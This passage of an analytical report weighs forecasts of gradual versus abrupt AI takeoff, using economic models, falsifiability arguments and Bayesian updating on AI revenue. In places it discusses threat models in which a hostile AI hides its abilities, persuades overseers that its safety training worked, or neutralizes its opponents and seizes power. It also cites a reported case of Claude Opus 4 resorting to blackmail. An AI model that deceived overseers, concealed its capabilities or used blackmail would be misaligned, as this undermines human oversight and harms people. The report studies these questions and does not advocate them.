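Weak links also make the effect of steady automation look sudden. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *s*), so automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. If AI takes over another 5 percent of the economy every year, the first doubling takes ten years and the one from 90 to 95 percent takes one year, although automation never speeds up. Christiano would still win the doubling test, because output triples in the four years before that final doubling, as automation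 goes from 70 to 90 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth in income per person. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth that rises this gradually would very likely pass the doubling test.

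In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the first 75 years whether or not machines will eventually be able to do every task. Growth later explodes if they can and fades if they can't, but an observer couldn't use growth figures from those 75 years to predict which would happen.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. The two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how quickly machines had taken over tasks, a step they call "heroic". By their main estimate, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak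 links. Past automation can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine had the potential to do all the tasks.

### Equipment and reorganization

Some bottlenecks are physical. In the growth model from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited thinking by AI would raise world output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so this limit alone wouldn't prevent Christiano's four-year doubling.

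Companies also have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the factory around many small motors, which took decades. Growth can even slow at first, while companies are paying for the changes but not yet benefiting from them.

If such delays get shorter as AI improves, smooth technical progress can produce an abrupt economic change. Suppose one AI system appears now and takes ten years to spread through the economy, a better one appears in five years and takes five, and a third appears in nine years and takes one. All three reach their full effect ten years from now. *Takeoff speeds report* therefore distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its effects grow, and either can be faster. Yudkowsky's scenario of heavy regulation is the extreme case.

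### Goods that become very cheap

Even the output that AI does produce may add little to the official total. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that real output growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. If people spend 2 percent of their money on translation and the amount of translation doubles, output rises by about 1.4 percent. If translation then becomes so cheap that it takes only 0.02 percent of spending, another doubling adds about 0.014 percent. Further progress on a problem therefore adds less to measured growth the more completely AI has solved it.

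New goods can lower measured growth even as they make everyone better off. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows 1 percent a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls toward 1 percent, even though they have as much food as before and music too. He also constructs an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes, because people always shift their spending to goods that are still scarce.

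A more familiar problem for statisticians is that people value free products but don't pay for them. Surveys could in principle fix that by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Trammell thinks the problem with shifting tastes is deeper, because there is no single correct number for surveys to find.

This would affect the doubling test most after AI had automated nearly everything. Trammell gives about even odds that world growth never rises above ten times its current rate, even with very advanced automation. At ten times the current rate, or about 30 percent a year, output doubles in less than three years but never in one. Christiano would then win the test however suddenly the technology had arrived. Trammell accepts that measured output is a better guide over a few years, because the range of goods changes less. So cheap goods explain a few years of ordinary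 growth less well than AI's small initial size or the tasks it can't yet do.

### The point of no return may come first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the event that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that world output is therefore the wrong thing to watch in any case. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but different abilities might cause each, and the delays might differ. He saw no reason to expect the two to arrive together, and thought there was a good chance that the point of no return would come years earlier.

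World output responds late partly because AI can't speed up the world economy until it can do many people's jobs for less than those people cost. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run couldn't do that, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. New products also need testing and factories, which take time. Taking power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the people in charge that the safety method used to build it had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves and off the market.

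Jones similarly argues from economics that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because every link has to improve, but may bring the dangers forward, because damage to one link can be enough to cause harm. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made anyone much richer.

Kokotajlo pointed to European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and non-Western peoples could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He warned against relying on the analogy, which is limited because the conquests took about two centuries and the conquered peoples could see them happening without output statistics.

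His two invented scenarios are more useful because they show that the doubling test can be wrong in both directions. In one, AI improves gradually, earns large profits and alarms everyone, but its products take years to spread. Growth then jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between, so Christiano loses the test in a world much like the one he predicted. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so Christiano wins the test, but only after people have already lost control.

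Christiano was not persuaded, and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier products, so each generation of AI would have time to affect the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaced it.

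## Why the sharp-break forecast could not be refuted in advance

The sharp-break forecast would be wrong if world output doubled over a complete four-year period and people survived to measure it. The forecast is therefore falsifiable in Popper's strict sense. But it was hard to find anything that could count strongly against it sooner, while the economy was still growing at its usual rate.

### Testable, but only late

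Popper pointed out that nobody can falsify a claim that something exists at some unspecified place and time, because nobody can finish the search. The forecast "AI will one day end the world abruptly" has the same problem, because the day may still come after any number of years without a catastrophe.

A forecast that can be tested only after a long wait can still be refuted if it gives a date. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley forecast that a comet last seen in 1682 would return in 1758. Nobody could check for half a century, and Halley died in 1742. But if the comet had still not appeared a few years after 1758, his forecast would have been wrong. A German amateur astronomer saw it on Christmas Day 1758.

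The sharp-break forecast has no date, but it predicts that the abrupt change will come before any four-year doubling. A four-year doubling that came first would refute it, whatever the decade. If neither event ever happened, the forecast would never be settled. The same is true of the gradual forecast, which also predicts an order of events without a date.

Even a four-year doubling might come too late to help much. Both men lacked a test that would produce a result long enough before the predicted break for people to act on it.

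### The same near future

A week after their first debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano talked again, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting. In their published log, Yudkowsky explained that he worries more about AI than about coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology because he is "straight-up expecting AGI [artificial general intelligence] to be different". Christiano answered that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any short-term predictions about AI being different. He thought they both expected AI to resemble other technologies for now, and that each then assumed it would reach what he saw as the natural endpoint of that process.

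Yudkowsky later gave much the same description, writing that both of them were likely to extend straight lines for as long as there were any to extend. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and point out how much the world looked the way he had said. This seems right, and it applies to Christiano too. A few years of steady growth in computing power and AI investment would not favor his view over Yudkowsky's if Yudkowsky had expected the same growth.

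Other people have since had the same trouble as Yudkowsky, which suggests that he wasn't just being evasive. In July 2025, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, attended a workshop with one of the scenario's best-known critics. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were "all quite surprised when the effort failed", according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that the two camps later published in Asterisk. Both camps expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years and thought that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically the same. The *AI 2027* forecasters don't hold Yudkowsky's view, because they expect progress to be continuous, though very fast. But they disagree "wildly"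 with their critics about the long run, and both sides wanted to find a test.

### No witnesses

In Yudkowsky's main scenario, nobody is left to see that he was right, so the public argument can only be settled against him. This is both unfair to him and convenient for him, because he would go without vindication until the last day whether he was right or wrong.

If a sharp break is coming, someone who predicts normal economic growth every year will still be right almost every time until the world ends, so a long run of successes is poor evidence about how close the end is. Yudkowsky once made a similar complaint about people who are sceptical of AI progress. They say that some achievement will not happen in the next five, ten or twenty years, and they are often right for a while, because any given achievement arrives in only one year. But they keep saying this until about two years before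 it happens.

This problem comes from combining the sharp-break forecast with a forecast of extinction. If people survived an abrupt takeoff, whether it went well or they lost control, they would know that the break had been sharp, but too late to prepare for it.

### What the forecast allowed

Popper thought the more a theory rules out, the more informative it is about the world. Yudkowsky's view ruled out a four-year doubling and came close to ruling out trillions of dollars in AI revenue, but it was compatible with almost any smaller economic effect.

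In 2021, for example, Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and that its value would grow more like twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky guessed that a network the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already big enough to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if somebody worked out how to train it. But he wouldn't say when that would happen. The ability might come in a jump, or it might take twenty years of small improvements. His view would have fit a translation industry that grew suddenly, grew slowly, or gave its product away.

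Yudkowsky was open about this. He said he would not be surprised if the final stage began in 2022, but explained that he meant only that he couldn't rule it out, and was "just expressing my ignorance". A forecaster who doesn't know a number shouldn't invent one, and, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued, a theory can have content without predicting a particular quantity. But this also means that no outcome in the translation market can support Yudkowsky's view. Christiano called this an important asymmetry. His own view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also had implications for next year's revenue, so that revenue could count against it.

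### Forecasters who expect no takeoff

Even if normal growth did count against the gradual forecast, it would not follow that a sharp break was coming. Some people expect neither.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They argue that researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies need longer to build useful applications, and people and institutions need longer still to adopt them. They reject fast takeoff. They recall in their online guide to the essay that when the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025.

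Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons overlap with Yudkowsky's argument about regulation and slow adoption. They note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. They also cite a survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Facts like these support both views about equally. But Yudkowsky expects a future AI to be capable enough to get around the barriers, while Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits are external to AI systems, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

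Suppose someone gives a sharp break a 10 percent chance, a gradual takeoff 40 percent and no takeoff 50 percent. Suppose also that many years of ordinary growth rule out the gradual takeoff, and that the other two views predicted this growth equally well. The sharp break rises to about 17 percent and no takeoff to about 83 percent. Yudkowsky's view has become more likely relative to Christiano's, but no takeoff is still five times as likely as a sharp break, as it was before. People would need another kind of evidence to favor a sharp break over no takeoff.

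Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to test. They say that many readers find it "almost tautological", and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because they expect slow effects even from fast technical progress. They also decline to describe what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. But they do make some testable predictions, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

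The two men also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Their opponents on the *AI 2027* side say in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement in the next two to ten years. Both sides would therefore learn more from watching AI research than world output.

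### Which assumption to give up

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a physical hypothesis in isolation. A prediction always depends on several assumptions, such as that a theory of light is correct and that the telescope works. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

Yudkowsky's forecast about output depends on weaker AI having little economic effect, either because regulators block it or because it isn't general enough, and on lethal AI arriving before that changes. In the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, he considered what would happen if regulators didn't block weaker AI. He imagined a version of Earth with open borders and few limits on housing or medicine, where people had already built new cities for driverless cars that handle 99 percent of situations, with fences to keep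 out all other traffic. He found it "very plausible" that output in such a world would double before AGI had a very large effect on it, though perhaps not within four years.

If world output had doubled in the 2020s, Yudkowsky's forecast about output would have been wrong, but he could have concluded that regulators were weaker than he had thought. He could still have believed that there is a threshold of generality and that crossing it is fatal.

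That could be legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists normally, and often sensibly, protect a theory's central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Mercury also strayed, and some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and Newton's theory eventually turned out to be at fault. Lakatos considered a research program progressive if its adjustments predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explained away what had already happened.

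By this standard, slow adoption is a respectable assumption, because Yudkowsky stated it in 2021, before the AI boom, and it predicts that AI should spread faster where there are fewer rules. The idea that a hostile AI is hiding its abilities is more likely to become another Vulcan. To avoid that, its defenders need to say what investigators should find if they examine the inner workings of such an AI or catch one that hides its abilities less carefully.

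### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the strongest version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI built with anything like current methods will end up with alien goals and kill everyone.

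The critics ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that also predicts something about existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that today's friendly chatbots are weak evidence, because companies trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues answer that one could doubt anybody's friendliness in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

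They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of adjusting their account after the fact. They say the two did not foresee language models, or that AI as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with both.

This last accusation is the most damaging, because Lakatos's test is about exactly that. But the essay's claims conflict. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no testable predictions, and also that it would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely catch them doing. If the theory does predict frequent plots, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The two sides also interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say that alien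 drives would produce exactly this behavior. Their critics reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. Neither reading is worth much unless somebody says beforehand which kinds of misbehavior would look alien and which would look human.

The essay is mostly about motives, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts of output, but it does touch on abruptness. The critics argue that people can make AI safe by trial and error, as they did with cars and planes, because AI will go through a long stage of being hard to control but unable to take over. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that people try to enslave. They say it hardly matters how quickly the dragons grow up, because the adults will roast their owners either way.

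Kokotajlo has objected to the complaint that Yudkowsky's forecast is unfalsifiable. In his view, a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to another theory. If two theories make the same predictions up to some date, data from before that date can't favor either one. Yudkowsky made testable predictions that differed from those of people who thought general AI was impossible or centuries away, and he has done well against them. He and Christiano mostly agreed about the near future, so if near-term data don't test Yudkowsky's view, they don't test Christiano's either.

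This correction is useful, but the two views are not always as equal as it suggests. If one forecaster says an industry will double next year and another says it might do anything, the first deserves more credit if it doubles. A claim that is hard to check can still be true, but anyone who is very confident of it needs to explain why.

### Predictable ends and unpredictable paths

Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there. Their usual example is a chess game between a human amateur and Stockfish, a leading chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict the moves it will play.

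A forecaster can be nearly sure that an event will happen within a given period without knowing exactly when. Physicists can calculate that a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 1/2⁶⁰ chance of lasting an hour, or about one in a quintillion, even though they can't predict the second in which it will decay.

But people are confident about these endings because they have seen many others like them. Stockfish has won a huge number of games, and physicists measured the half-life by watching large numbers of atoms decay. No one has seen an AI takeoff. People can sometimes predict an event that has never happened, such as a particular asteroid hitting the Earth. But the calculation that gives the date of impact also gives the asteroid's position next Tuesday, which astronomers can check. Similarly, forecasters who expected Covid-19 to infect millions within five months had some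 idea of how many people it would infect within two.

Some cases lack such checks. Leonardo da Vinci believed that people could build flying machines, because birds fly, and he was right, though nobody managed it for about four centuries. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, and it would be strange if they were the best that physics allows. This is a good argument that machines could become much smarter than people, but a weak one that they would kill everyone, just as Leonardo could learn little from birds about what people would do with airplanes.

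The defense also helps much less with the forecast this report examines, because "World output stays on trend until the end" is a prediction about the path. A person can't call the path unpredictable and also call it "massively overdetermined" that there will be no four-year doubling along the way. Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for that. He said that world output is "the sum of more little things than almost anything else", and that its production passes through so many stages that speeding up one of them barely moves the total. This argument has some support, since computers became vastly cheaper without changing the trend of American growth. But that support comes from the ordinary economic record, so people can use the same record to dispute the argument.

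### Smooth measures chosen afterward

The gradual forecast is also hard to refute, because after any surprise its defenders can look for some quantity that was rising smoothly all along. In his comments on "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Christiano published with their debate, Yudkowsky guaranteed that people would be able to do this after even the fastest takeoff. For example, an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one.

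People argued about this after GPT-3 came out. One commenter had plotted the progress of language models by their perplexity on a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/20 would score 20, as if it were choosing at random among twenty words. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on this graph, so the commenter concluded that it had been fairly predictable.

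Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that people cared about GPT-3 because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, not because of its perplexity, and that no one could tell from the perplexity curve at what score this ability would appear. He asked the commenter to name one person who had predicted it in 2018, and the commenter named no one. Yudkowsky agreed and called the procedure a shell game in which the abilities people notice arrive in jumps, somebody points to a smooth underlying line, and everyone is then supposed to expect the abilities to change smoothly.

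The commenter had a fair answer to part of this. Human ratings of how sensible and specific one Google chatbot's replies were had improved almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, so the smooth measure sometimes does track what people care about. Christiano answered more directly by offering to predict the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, or its score on any benchmark in use. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones.

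A similar argument about Go went further because the measure predated AlphaGo. Christiano had a graph of Go programs' strength in "stones", the head start that a weaker player receives, which showed them improving by about one stone a year since 1980. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, which put it roughly on trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched through possible measures for one that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph already existed in 2014. He had also initially estimated that DeepMind's later, stronger version was about five or six years ahead of the same trend. After rechecking the numbers, he settled on ten years and conceded that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

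The doubling test has the same advantage as the Go graph because Christiano chose its measure, world output, in 2018 and can't switch to a smoother one after a sharp break. He can still argue about how to value the output of AI research, which would matter in a close case, but no accounting method would hide a jump from 3 percent growth to the end of the world.

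## How far an observation should shift belief between the two

In 2023 Christiano worked out how far AI revenue, the yearly income from selling general-purpose AI systems, should shift belief between the two forecasts. He guessed that it would be about $1 billion that year and reach $10 billion within two or three years, which it did. He thought this was already evidence for a gradual takeoff, and he was frustrated that Yudkowsky and others who expected a sharp break would not acknowledge it.

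### Counting in powers of ten

Christiano's calculation concerns the peak annual revenue that AI reaches before economic growth becomes explosive. Under the gradual forecast, this peak is tens of trillions of dollars. Under the sharp-break forecast it is lower, but nobody had told him how much lower, so he assumed it could be anywhere from $10 million, the scale of "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly over the six powers of ten in that range, so a peak between $10 million and $100 million is as likely as one between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

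When revenue passes $1 billion, it has grown through two of the six powers of ten. Under this version of the sharp-break forecast, there was a one-third chance of a break before then, and so a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion without one. Under the gradual forecast, reaching it without a break was practically certain. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 2/3, or 3/2 in favor of the gradual forecast. For revenue of *R* dollars, the ratio is 6/(13 − log₁₀ *R*).

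| AI revenue passes | Chance of getting this far, if the break is sharp | Ratio in favor of gradual | Belief in a sharp break, starting at 33% | Belief in a sharp break, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 | 25% | 86% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 20% | 82% |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 | 14% | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 | 8% | 60% |

The last two columns assume that one of the two forecasts is right. They are calculated by converting the starting belief to odds and dividing by the ratio. A belief of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Someone who started at 90 percent would therefore still think a sharp break more likely than not when AI revenue reached $1 trillion. Each tenfold rise in revenue also shifts the odds more than the one before. Passing $100 million divides the odds of a sharp break by only 1.2, while going from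 $100 billion to $1 trillion halves them.

Christiano separately estimated that the rapid growth in revenue and investment favored, by more than 4 to 1, the idea that deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, would transform the world if companies kept scaling it up. His own belief in this had risen from 25 to 50 percent. But this idea is about whether today's methods will work, so someone could accept it and still expect a sudden takeoff.

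A commenter pointed out that a factor of four is only two bits of evidence (one bit doubles the odds). Yudkowsky could accept both bits and still think a sharp break by far the most likely outcome. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much as anyone normally gets when comparing realistic views of a messy subject. He added that ten such factors would take a person from 99.9 percent confidence to 50 percent, so people shouldn't ignore even a couple of them every few years. His arithmetic is right if the ten observations are independent, but rising revenue, investment and share prices during a single boom are closer to one observation than to three.

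### Alice and Bob

In Christiano's table, every increase in revenue favors the gradual forecast, and nothing could favor a sharp break. He expected people to object to this and answered with an example. Alice thinks the world will end at time *t* = 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. Alice is certain that the world will still exist at any time *t* before 1, while Bob gives that a probability of 1 − *t*. If the world does survive to time *t*, the ratio in Alice's favor is 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 at the halfway point and 10 when nine-tenths of the time has passed. Bob's view inevitably becomes less likely as long as the world survives.

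Alice corresponds to the gradual forecaster and Bob to the sharp-break forecaster. Elapsed time corresponds to growth in revenue, with each tenfold increase counting as a sixth of the total.

The example is fair to Bob, because an early break would prove him right at once. Suppose someone starts out undecided between the two forecasts. There is a one-in-six chance that a sharp break comes before revenue reaches $1 billion, which would raise their belief in a sharp break to 100 percent. There is a five-in-six chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 40 percent. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 50 percent, so the small chance of proving Bob right balances the steady small losses his forecast otherwise takes.

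Someone who doesn't expect the world to end at all gains credibility relative to Bob exactly as fast as Alice does. One commenter made this point about the real dispute, arguing that on Christiano's reasoning, the absence of a takeoff so far should also shift belief from Yudkowsky toward people who think general AI is impossible.

### Whether silence is a prediction

Steven Byrnes objected that Christiano had misrepresented his view. Byrnes expected a fast takeoff, but he thought that large language models were not an early form of general AI. He therefore treated a question about their revenue as one about ordinary software. He would answer it by looking at what the products could do and how large their markets were, without using his views on takeoff.

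He compared this to physics. A physicist can use the conservation of energy to calculate the total energy released when tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decays, but not its half-life. It would be silly to claim that the law therefore predicts a half-life anywhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and then to count the measured value against the law.

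*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives some support to Byrnes because it separates ignorance from randomness. If you know only that between one and four sides of a six-sided die have a star, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving a single number would hide how little you know. Similarly, if someone who expects a sharp break gives no probability for revenue passing $100 billion, the ratio in favor of the gradual forecast could be anything from 1 upward. Revenue passing that level can't favor a sharp break, but Christiano's figure of 3 depends on a spread that he chose himself.

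Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed has implications for weaker AI systems, even though a theory of general AI may well have none. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff expects weaker AI not to transform the world first, because if it did, the takeoff would be gradual, whatever happened later. So the sharp-break forecast must rule out some level of earlier impact, and its defenders should say what that level is. He asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

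Byrnes suggested that AI short of general intelligence might level off at about the importance of the internet or the automobile. He argued that nobody reasonable would have expected it to level off below $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists were using bad machine translation in the 1990s. AI passing $1 billion was therefore no evidence, because everyone's view already implied it. The controversial part of Christiano's view was that AI would become a $100 trillion industry.

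Christiano didn't think the early success had been so obvious. He thought people could not have known in advance that a system trained to imitate human writing would be able to handle customer support or help programmers. But he was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion.

Byrnes seems right about the bottom of the range, and Christiano seems right that it needs a top. How far an observation should shift belief depends heavily on both ends.

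| Where the sharp-break forecaster expects AI revenue to peak | Ratio at $1 billion | At $10 billion | At $100 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Putting all the probability near the top

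The bottom row describes someone who is sure that a sharp break will come when AI revenue is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. This person learns nothing until revenue reaches $1 trillion. The ratio then rises to 2 at about $3.2 trillion and to 10 at about $7.9 trillion. Revenue would take about two years to cross the range if it tripled every year, or one year if it grew tenfold, so the test would give very little lead time.

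This position also rules out a break at lower revenue. Someone who held it in 2023, when revenue was about $1 billion, could not also have warned that the world might end within a year, unless revenue could first grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky, who in 2021 could not rule out a final stage beginning in 2022, must have put some probability on a break at very low revenue, though he never said how much. If he put 20 percent on a break anywhere below $1 trillion, the ratio when revenue passes $1 trillion without a break is 1/0.8, or 1.25. A forecaster who assigns a higher probability to an imminent break has to concede more as revenue grows without one.

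One reason to expect a ceiling is that there may be two kinds of thinking, only one of which leads to general intelligence. The commenter who had counted the bits thought Yudkowsky believed something like this. On this view, the relevant evidence is whether AI can do things that the weaker kind of thinking should not allow, not how much money it earns. Christiano had seen only vague accounts of the distinction and wanted a list of tasks that language models would never manage.

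Byrnes thought language models could invent new concepts, learn them permanently, and find and fix inconsistencies in their own beliefs, but only a little, and not reliably enough to keep doing so in a loop without going astray. He expected them mainly to assist smart people, not replace them, though he added that he could be totally wrong. People can test limits like these directly, without converting the results into dollars.

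### What a stall would mean

If rising revenue favors the gradual forecast, flat or falling revenue must count against it, because when an event is more likely under one forecast than the other, its absence is less likely under that forecast.

This is hard to see in Christiano's calculation because it has no deadline. Revenue that stalls at $50 billion for ten years might still pass $100 billion in the eleventh, so the stall never counts against the gradual forecast. With a deadline, it can. Suppose that gradual forecasters give an 80 percent chance that revenue will pass some level within three years, and sharp-break forecasters give 40 percent. If revenue passes that level in time, the ratio is 80/40, or 2 in favor of gradual. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60/20, or 3 in favor of sharp. Christiano made a prediction of this kind when he expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three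 years, and he should have moved toward Yudkowsky's view if it had stayed at $1 billion. His bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad was another such prediction.

But a stall, like ordinary growth, would mostly support the view that there will be no takeoff. Suppose again that someone starts with 40 percent on a gradual takeoff, 10 percent on a sharp one and 50 percent on none, and that revenue has only a 10 percent chance of passing the level in time if there is no takeoff. If revenue falls short, the probability of a gradual takeoff drops to about 14 percent and the probability of no takeoff rises to 76 percent. The probability of a sharp takeoff stays at about 10 percent, although it triples relative to that of a gradual one.

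### Judging ability and revenue together

The observation that would favor a sharp break is very capable AI with little economic effect. Byrnes saw a little of this in the $1 billion revenue figure. He agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do should change their mind about them, but once he had done so, he was surprised by how low the revenue was.

These invented probabilities show why nobody can interpret revenue without knowing what AI can do. Suppose both forecasters give an even chance that AI will be able to do most office work by a certain year. If it can, the gradual forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that revenue will be high, and the sharp-break forecaster gives 30 percent. If it can't, both give 10 percent.

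| Ability | Revenue | Probability if gradual | Probability if sharp | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40% | 15% | 2.7 for gradual |
| High | Low | 10% | 35% | 3.5 for sharp |
| Low | High | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Low | Low | 45% | 45% | 1 |

Someone who saw only that revenue was low would calculate a ratio of 80/55, or about 1.5 in favor of a sharp break. That ratio is too high if AI is not very capable, since low revenue is then no evidence, and too low if AI is capable, since low revenue then favors a sharp break much more strongly. Someone who looked only at ability would learn nothing about which forecaster was right, because both made the same prediction about it.

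Only some reasons for expecting a sharp break lead to the second row of the table. Yudkowsky's argument about regulation is one of them, because it implies that capable AI will go unused. But his argument about a threshold of generality implies that AI will not be capable of most work until shortly before the catastrophe. Several years of highly capable AI without a catastrophe would therefore count against the threshold argument, even if the AI made little money.

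High measured ability with low revenue also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, and it may only mean that the tests exaggerate what AI can do. A system that passes a law exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's job. The ability is evidence for a sharp break only if employers could use it immediately if the rules and their own habits allowed it.

### Expected dates

Companies need time to adopt a new AI ability, so low revenue a month after it appears is uninformative, but if revenue is still low three years later, that is much harder for someone who forecasts a gradual takeoff to explain. However, if AI's abilities improve fast enough, AI will always look underused, because most of what it can do will be new.

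It also matters when someone expects general AI to arrive. Christiano thought the most realistic way to expect a sharp break without predicting anything about existing systems was to expect general AI very soon. Another commenter understood Yudkowsky in roughly this way, as expecting revenue to grow, at whatever rate, until general AI arrives and ends the process, probably before AI is a ten-trillion-dollar industry.

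Time passing without a break is the evidence against this version of the sharp-break forecast, and revenue matters only as a rough measure of that time. Suppose the forecast implies a 10 percent chance of a break each year. The chance of no break in three years is then 73 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favor of a forecaster who expected no break yet. Over seven years, the chance is 48 percent and the ratio is 2.1. Revenue reaching $100 billion without a break is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast if it takes three years than if it takes seven. If the forecast instead depends on weak AI being unable to earn much, the ratio at $100 billion is the same however long revenue takes to get there.

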